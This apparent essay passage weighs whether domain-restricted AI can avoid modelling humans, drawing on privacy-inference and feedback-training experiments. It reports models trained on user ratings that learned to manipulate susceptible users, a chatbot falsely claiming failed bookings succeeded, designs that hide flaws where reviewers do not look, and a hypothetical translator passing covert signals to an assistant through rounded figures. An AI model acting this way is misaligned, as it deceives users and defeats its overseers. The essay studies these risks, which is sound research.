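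| None at the start, so only later replies could help | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others |
| Favourite colour, red or blue, in the notes | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with notes about gullibility |

Of these clues, favourite colour is the most informative for a domain-restricted AI. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to influence, so the model must have learned the connection from the ratings rather than from what it knew about people. An engineering assistant could do the same with the reviewer's initials in the corner of a drawing, without knowing that the letters stand for a person.

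In these experiments, the model's behavior depended on both what it learned in training and the information in its context. Training taught the model that encouraging a certain kind of user earns reward, and the context identified that kind of user. Before training, the model behaved well even though the context already contained the notes. After training, it still behaved well when it saw no sign that the user was susceptible. The results therefore don't show that a model can discover a user's weakness from the context alone. Even when the opening messages were identical and the model had to rely on the user's later replies, training had already taught it which replies suggested a susceptible user.

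Deleting notes about the user has limited benefits for the same reason. It removes the evidence about one person but leaves the learned rule in the weights, so the next person with the same trait can still trigger it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular signal.

It also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but could lead to subtler behaviour. In another setting, the chatbot had to make bookings with a tool that always failed, and learned to claim that it had succeeded. After the researchers used another model to filter the training data, the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking.

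These experiments used simulated users, whose ratings were consistent in a way that real people's might not be. Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, but no other team appears to have published a direct replication of the targeting result. Carroll worked on both this study and the failed replication. He and his fellow critics don't doubt that the general incentive exists. They write that training on user feedback, which they distinguish from training on paid annotators' judgements, has already produced such behaviour in real products.

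The difference is mostly in how much information the model has about the person judging its output. It usually has none about the particular annotator, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Users reveal information about themselves in their messages, and a memory feature saves it. Engineers who review an assistant's designs every week are much like users in this respect, even if reviewing is their job. A developer could make them more like annotators by assigning designs to them at random and not telling the assistant who will review each one.

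### Knowledge of people, or only a score

Removing text about people would make some of this behaviour much harder to learn. A model that has never read a story can't tell that someone wants one retold for children, and encouraging a gambler takes knowledge of what gamblers like to hear. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and a system trained only on mechanics would be very unlikely to produce a flattering sentence by chance.

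The system would produce designs that differ in neatness, in the number of figures, and in how easy their faults are to find. If developers trained it on reviewers' approvals, training could select for those differences. For example, if reviewers rejected half of the designs with a flaw in the main drawing and a tenth of those with a flaw in an appendix, training would favour designs whose flaws are in the appendix, even if the system did not know that people get tired or skip appendices. The system could also learn a separate pattern for each reviewer if their habits differed and the context showed who was reviewing.

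Such a system would have the second grade of human model, one that predicts what a particular reviewer will approve. It would still model very little of human psychology in general, so it might fail with a new reviewer whose habits were unlike anyone else's.

The evidence is weaker for feedback that only enters the context. Predicting what a reviewer will accept doesn't make a system seek her approval. Chat models often do seek it, because their developers trained them on human approval. A domain-restricted AI trained only on whether its calculations are correct might notice that a reviewer never opens the appendices and have no tendency to exploit this. It could acquire that tendency if it were instructed to get the design approved, or if it had been rewarded in training for satisfying whatever test the context described. Many technical tasks provide such training, since a program that writes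 code until the tests pass is learning to produce code that passes them.

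## Tests of narrower interfaces

The argument for leakage starts from the claim that a system's inputs depend on facts about people. This is true of an assistant that takes free text, files and comments, but a developer could build one with a narrow interface, which restricts the form or amount of what people can send. For example, the footbridge engineer might fill in a form instead of typing a message, or a program might test the designs in her place.

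Most experiments on narrower interfaces come from privacy research. They test whether a chat model can still infer someone's age or city, not whether an engineering assistant can still predict what a reviewer will accept.

### Masking and rewriting text

The smallest change is to keep free text and clean it before the system receives it. In their 2023 study of Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues tested this with a commercial Microsoft Azure tool that looked for names, places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and words for types of people, such as "husband", and replaced what it found with asterisks. GPT-4 correctly inferred about 86% of locations from the original comments and about 55% from the masked ones.

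Masking worked best on facts that people had more or less stated. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the facts that human readers had rated easiest to infer, but by only 8 points on the hardest. The comment about waiting for a hook turn, for example, names no place, so the tool would have nothing to remove.

A later method uses a language model's inferences to decide what to change. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, had one model infer facts about the writer and a second model rewrite the passages that revealed them. The first model then tried to infer facts from the new version, and the process repeated for up to five rounds. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, also gave the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced the inference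 and a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

The table shows how often a model could still infer the facts.

| Test | Original text | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, 2023, location only | about 86% | about 55% | not tested |
| Staab and colleagues, 2024, eight facts | 86.7% | 66.3% | 41.6% |
| Yan and colleagues, synthetic comments | 71.2% | 56.0% | 26.7–28.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, synthetic profiles | 70.6% | 62.0% | 33.9–40.7% |

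GPT-4 made the inferences in the first two rows. In the last two, GPT-4o made them for the original and rewritten text, while the figures for masked text come from earlier work with GPT-4. The ranges show how the results varied with the rewriting model. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the older method left slightly less to infer from the synthetic comments than the newer one did (25.7% against 26.7%).

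Some of the remaining accuracy is guesswork. In a test with a Llama 2 model, rewriting reduced accuracy on gender from 79% to 53%, which is about chance, and accuracy on location from 74% to 7%. After three rounds of the 2024 method, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46% of the time. Countries are easier to guess than cities, and clues to them are harder to remove.

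Rewriting loses some of the meaning. In the 2024 study, 50 people compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Masked texts scored 0.47 and rewritten texts 0.73, but the score for rewriting fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. When Yan and colleagues had a language model judge usefulness, their method scored between 81 and 87 out of 100, compared with 88 to 92 for the older one. A small loss of meaning that matters little in a forum comment could be serious in a load specification.

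Asking users to rewrite their own text takes fewer resources, but most attempts failed in the survey by Wang and colleagues, where participants often just paraphrased. Automatic paraphrasing did no better in the 2024 study, where it barely reduced GPT-4's accuracy and considerably damaged the text.

Masking and rewriting protect least against systems that can search the web, the threat that *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) addresses. A developer can cut off a domain-restricted AI's web access. But *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites evidence that models can infer identities during ordinary analytical tasks without being told to, and they may not always need a web search. For example, an assistant with a year of project files might work out that "Reviewer 4" is the person who designed the older bridge.

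These methods mostly remove clues that a domain-restricted AI couldn't have interpreted anyway, such as slang or a reference to a television programme, and leave its best evidence in place. A rewriting model can hide where the engineer lives, but it would have to delete her instruction to hide that she rejected a slender arch for a heavier beam.

### Trimming prompts

Another approach is to delete whatever the task doesn't need. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tried to measure how much could be deleted from 315 real chatbot requests and 218 medical and legal exam questions, all containing personal details. A program could keep each detail, make it vaguer ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or remove it. The program started from the most heavily trimmed version of each prompt and restored information step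 by step until the model's answer was good enough.

For the chatbot requests, a program put the missing details back into the answer, and another model then judged whether it was as good as the answer to the full prompt. For the exam questions, the model had to choose the right answer five times in a row.

| Model and task | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chatbot requests | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
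| GPT-4.1, exam questions | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, chatbot requests | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Two other language models then tried to recover the missing details from the trimmed prompts. Depending on the dataset, they recovered 3–8% of the removed details and 6–15% of those made vaguer. In one collection of chatbot requests, their success rate fell from 90% to zero for names and from 85% to 8% for occupations.

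These results show that people include many personal details that a capable model doesn't need, but they don't yet give a developer a working filter. The search tested whether an answer was good enough by comparing it with the answer to the full prompt, so the model had to receive everything before anyone could know what to leave out. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to predict which details were unnecessary, the models usually kept more personal information than the search had found necessary.

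The study also counted only details that a program recognised as personal, such as names, places and employers. A request can contain none of these and still show that its author is impatient. Studies of prompt length also don't establish how much a shorter prompt would reveal about its author. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that, on average, 65% of the characters in a prompt with worked examples could be removed without changing the output, by the paper's measure, but the remaining 35% might contain all of the information about the author.

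The difference between GPT-5 and the tiny Qwen model complicates the idea of combining narrow prompts with data curation. It may arise because a model with more knowledge can fill in what a trimmed prompt leaves out. When planning a trip, for example, it can draw on information about what travellers usually want. A domain-restricted AI lacks this knowledge, so its users might have to spell out preferences that GPT-5 can infer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation. GPT-5's better reasoning could also explain the difference, and a domain-restricted AI could be good at reasoning too.

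### How much a form can carry

With a fixed form, a developer can calculate a limit on leakage without running any experiment. Suppose the engineer orders a design by filling in 12 fields, each with 8 options. A choice among 8 options carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the whole form carries at most:

12 × 3 = 36 bits

This allows 8¹², or about 69 billion, different forms, so one form can carry up to 36 bits. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. One form has enough capacity to identify anyone alive, and a thousand forms could carry up to 36,000 bits. For comparison, a typed request of 1,000 characters carries roughly 1,240 bits at 1.24 bits per character, the rate at which the language model from 1913 can encode text of its own period.

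The 36 bits are an upper limit on leakage, rather than an estimate of it, because they count every way in which forms can differ, whatever the cause. The river determines the span, and the soil determines much of the foundation. Two engineers ordering the same bridge might therefore fill in most of the form identically, and those fields would reveal nothing about how the engineers differ.

The options are also rarely equally popular. If 90% of users choose the same option in a field and the other 10% spread evenly over the remaining seven, the field carries about 0.75 bits on average instead of 3. Twelve such fields carry at most 9 bits.

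Repeated forms also reveal less than the multiplication suggests. If an engineer belongs to one of eight types of client, her forms can reveal at most 3 bits about her type, even if she sends a thousand. Additional forms can make the system surer of her type until it is certain. The 36,000 bits would all be information about people only if every choice on every form depended on some new fact about them.

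The ceiling holds only if the developer counts everything the system receives. If users may leave fields blank, each field has nine possible values and the ceiling rises to 38 bits. If the system also receives the time of day to the nearest second, the time can add as many as 16.4 bits, nearly half as much as the form. An engineer who submits most of her forms after midnight might be less careful than one who submits them at ten in the morning.

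A developer could run an experiment to raise the lower bound on how much information the forms contain about engineers' habits. She could collect forms from engineers whose habits she knows and train a classifier to predict the habits from the forms. If the classifier succeeded on new engineers, the forms would contain at least some of this information, while the capacity calculation gives the most they could contain. A low score would be weaker evidence, since a better classifier might succeed.

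Even a low limit on how many bits the assistant receives doesn't guarantee safety. In the earlier example of two types of reviewer, three verdicts, which carry at most 3 bits, were enough to make the assistant 88% sure that the reviewer judged by presentation. So if a form reduces a request from a thousand bits to 36 but has a field that records whether the engineer accepted the last design, it may greatly improve her privacy while doing very little to stop the assistant from predicting what she will approve.

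### Formal specifications

Some tasks need no form because their input is already compact and formal. AlphaFold, for example, takes protein sequences written in an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter carries up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so a sequence of 300 letters can carry nearly 1,300 bits. But evolution produced nearly all of this information. If a biologist picks one of a million known proteins, her choice carries at most 20 bits, and most of that probably reflects which disease her laboratory studies. A sequence she designed herself could reveal more about her, as finished code does about its author.

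Formal theorem statements can also carry information about the people who write them. Their language is precise enough for a program to check a proof, but mathematicians still choose how to name variables, order assumptions and break a result into parts. Experiments on code suggest that such habits could identify the author. A program could standardise the names and the order before the AI system receives the statement. The choice of theorem would still show what mathematicians find interesting, but little about what misleads them.

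The drawback is that somebody has to turn a wish into a specification. The footbridge engineer wants a low parapet so that walkers can see the river. She could specify a maximum height of 1.1 metres without mentioning walkers or views. The assistant might then run a thick pipe along the top of the parapet rail, or put a solid wind barrier outside the low parapet. Either design could meet every number she specified and still block the view.

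*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty in giving goals to AI systems. A foolproof specification could require listing exponentially many unacceptable behaviours. The engineer might add a rule against wind barriers after seeing the first design and a rule against pipes after the second. Each correction makes the specification safer, but also shows the assistant a little more of what people want from a bridge.

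AlphaFold avoids this because a protein folds the same way whoever asks about it. Formal inputs should therefore work best for prediction and proof, and less well for design, where the right answer depends partly on what the client likes.

### Automatic tests

Automatic tests replace the reviewer's verdict, the input that most directly reveals what she will accept. For example, a simulator might calculate how far each proposed bridge sags and return pass or fail.

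A suite of 50 such tests returns up to 50 bits per design, far more than a yes-or-no verdict. But over time, a program that always applies the same rule reveals less about people than a human reviewer does. The test results depend only on the assistant's designs and the tests, so by the data processing inequality, the assistant can't learn more from them about the person who wrote the tests than the tests themselves contain. This holds however many results it sees, as long as nobody revises the tests in response to its designs. A human reviewer can reveal something new with every verdict, because she gets tired and changes her mind.

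The tests can still contain the most important information, which is what their author overlooked. If an engineer writes tests for bridge designs and forgets about vibration, a system trained to pass them may produce bridges that sway. It would have learned to exploit her oversight without receiving a message from her. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues provides some evidence of this, because its automatic tests imitated the ones that human reviewers write, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Automatic tests are therefore safer when they depend on a physical measurement or a proof than when they imitate a person's judgement.

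Few valuable tasks have tests of that kind. In the discussion after his conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested games such as Go, some mathematics and perhaps physics within a simulator. He hoped people could turn harder scientific problems into questions of this sort, but said he didn't know how to get from there to something like reliable brain-scanning technology. Relying on tests of results also means giving up process feedback, and therefore some control over how the system reasons.

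### No memory between sessions

A developer can also limit how much evidence accumulates by clearing the context after each session and storing no notes. In the example of two types of reviewer, seeing a reviewer accept one neat but flawed design makes the assistant only 31% sure that the reviewer judges by presentation. If each session covers one review and nothing carries over, the assistant's confidence never rises above 31%.

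This protection fails if the assistant gets the history another way. The engineer might upload a design file that contains all of her earlier comments, or paste in last week's conversation to save time. The developer might train the next version of the assistant on the logs, which moves the evidence from the context into the weights. Even without earlier history, a dozen exchanges in one long session could reveal as much as a dozen short sessions with memory.

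No experiment described so far measures how clearing the context would affect a domain-restricted AI, but several suggest the benefits and drawbacks for ordinary models. Several models gave more sycophantic answers when Jain and colleagues supplied a memory profile, though the accompanying instruction may have been the main cause. However, emails from the writing assistant that Gao and colleagues built needed 3.7 times as much editing when the assistant had no information about its user.

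The drawbacks of a narrower interface would probably be smaller in engineering, where the project file for a bridge can store the load limits and the choice of steel without storing who rejected what. The developer would have to decide which entries are about the bridge and which are about the engineer, and some, such as "Use no arches", could be either.

### A translator between the user and the system

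All of these restrictions make work for the user. A developer could give that work to an intermediary, either a colleague or a second AI model. The intermediary would talk to the user in ordinary language and pass a completed form to the assistant.

Using a human translator takes time and money, and her own habits will influence how she fills in the form. But if she handles requests from many engineers, the assistant may be less able to tell the engineers apart. It might instead learn how the translator rounds her numbers, which would be little help with the people who review its designs.

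A model is cheaper, but it needs its own knowledge of people, including what they see and enjoy, to turn a remark about walkers and the river into a height limit. The rewriting experiments provide evidence of how closely this kind of protection depends on such knowledge. A model has to identify a phrase that gives away someone's age before it can remove it. In the 2024 study, larger models in the same family hid personal facts better for a given amount of damage to the text. When GPT-4 rewrote comments without first trying to infer the personal facts in them, the later test could recover about 10 percentage points more of those facts after five rounds.

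So a system with a translator still contains a human model, but in a separate component, which is useful only if the separation holds. Suppose the assistant designs the bridge and knows nothing about the reviewer, while the translator knows all about her but has no part in the design. If the assistant's drawings and calculations go to the reviewer unchanged, the assistant has no way to fit a flawed design to her weaknesses. But if the translator also writes the report that explains the design, it could make a bad bridge sound good. The reviewer would then be in the same position as the people reviewing the transit system in Kumar and Garrabrant's example.

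Training the two components together would weaken the separation further. If a developer rewarded both whenever the reviewer approved a design, the translator might learn to use the form to pass on what it knew about her. It could round the budget up for reviewers who check calculations and down for those who don't, and the assistant could learn what the rounding meant. This signal would take up only one of the form's 36 bits, and the budget would look ordinary to anyone reading the form.

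*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related proposal, in which a general AI without goals of its own generates training data for a narrow one. If developers choose a domain that gives the narrow system no expert knowledge of skills such as persuasion and hacking, they could have strong assurances that it can't escape human control by itself. The paper adds that several narrow systems with complementary skills might collude if they were agents that wanted to preserve themselves. A translator that understands people and an assistant that understands engineering have complementary skills in this sense. The paper presents collusion as a possibility and reports no experiment on how likely it is.

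### Blocking the use of information

Since some information always gets through, developers might try to stop a system from using it. The simplest method is to train the model to refuse questions about people. Developers had hardly begun doing this in 2023. When Staab and colleagues asked models from several companies to infer personal facts, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.7% by company. Many of the refusals from the company with the highest rate involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered another safety filter.

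Yan and colleagues showed that users can cause refusals by adding a short string to the end of their text. A search program changes the string at random and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to start its answer with "I apologize" or "I cannot". On synthetic comments, these strings reduced the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 53.7% to 1.7%, and the accuracy of three other open models to between 0% and 6.5%. The original text is unchanged, so almost no meaning is lost.

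The method has several limits. The search needs access to the model's output probabilities, so the researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right 13–18% of the time. Qwen2.5, a model that follows instructions closely, tended to apologise and then answer anyway. For that model, the researchers instead searched for strings that led it to a wrong answer, which reduced its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

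A bigger problem for an assistant that works with reviewers is that a model can refuse to state a fact and still use it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a model that almost never names a user's race when asked can still write a story to fit it. An assistant might likewise decline to describe a reviewer's habits and still put the flaw in an appendix. To find out whether a block works, a developer would have to examine the designs or the model's activations, as well as its answers to questions about people.

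LawZero's Scientist AI, by contrast, is a predictive model that is meant to understand people. Training may reward the model for accurate predictions, but never for their consequences. Under this rule, a developer could score an engineering assistant on how well it predicted the sag of a beam, but not on whether the reviewer liked the report. The assistant could still learn about reviewers, but training would not reward it for pleasing them. LawZero acknowledges that predictions that influence their own outcomes pose a difficulty. Its solution relies on accurately evaluating what would have happened if the model had given a different answer, and LawZero describes this evaluation as an open problem.

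LawZero would also restrict public use of the system. Users could ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, and a second copy of the system would filter out harmful questions. In a domain-restricted AI, such a filter would also have the translator problem, because recognising questions about people requires some knowledge of people. For example, "Which layout gets through review fastest?" doesn't mention anyone, but the answer depends on the reviewers.

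### What a useful system has to be told

Shah's objection to avoiding human models, made in response to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, applies equally to narrow interfaces. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and its developers have to select the behaviour they want. Each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. According to Shah, the most useful systems will therefore be those that receive the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what people want already has a human model, even if only implicitly. Systems that receive fewer bits will be less useful, and in some fields there will be a limit to how well they can perform.

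Suppose, for example, that describing a bridge takes 100 measurements, each with 10 sensible values. Picking out one design then takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits, and the engineer's form supplies at most 36. Mechanics and the building code could supply many of the other 296, since they determine, for instance, how deep a beam must be once the span and the load are known. The rest would have to come from defaults that the developers chose, which would reflect the developers' preferences instead of the client's.

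The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where physics does the least to determine the answer. It has little force against AlphaFold, which needs no information about its users' wishes beyond which protein they are interested in. It has more force against an assistant that designs bridges, and would be close to decisive against one that plans advertising campaigns. The trimming experiments show that GPT-5 can do without most of the personal details in a prompt, but they don't refute the objection, because GPT-5 already has a great deal of general information about what people want.

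Human oversight also leaks information. If Shah is right that its benefits outweigh the leakage, an interface narrow enough to exclude oversight would remove more protection than it adds. Garrabrant suggested that sufficiently strict procedures might partly solve this, by making overseers' feedback depend so little on their being human that well-intentioned aliens could replace them. In an engineering office, for example, a reviewer might fill in a checklist with a box for each required calculation and no space for remarks. She then couldn't report that something looked odd for a reason the checklist didn't anticipate.

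Garrabrant saw a small but not negligible chance that a system without human models would be enough to "save the world". He thought this chance justified more attention because so few people were working on the approach. Most safety research was adding human models, through feedback or attempts to learn people's values. He considered the danger of hidden manipulation in systems with human models different in kind from the danger of alien reasoning in systems without them. He wanted researchers to explore both approaches because he was satisfied with neither.

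Shah agreed that AlphaFold shows some scientific work needs no model of humans, but he would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people. He thought an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Even so, he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Developers could do this without first settling how much a narrow interface reveals about people.
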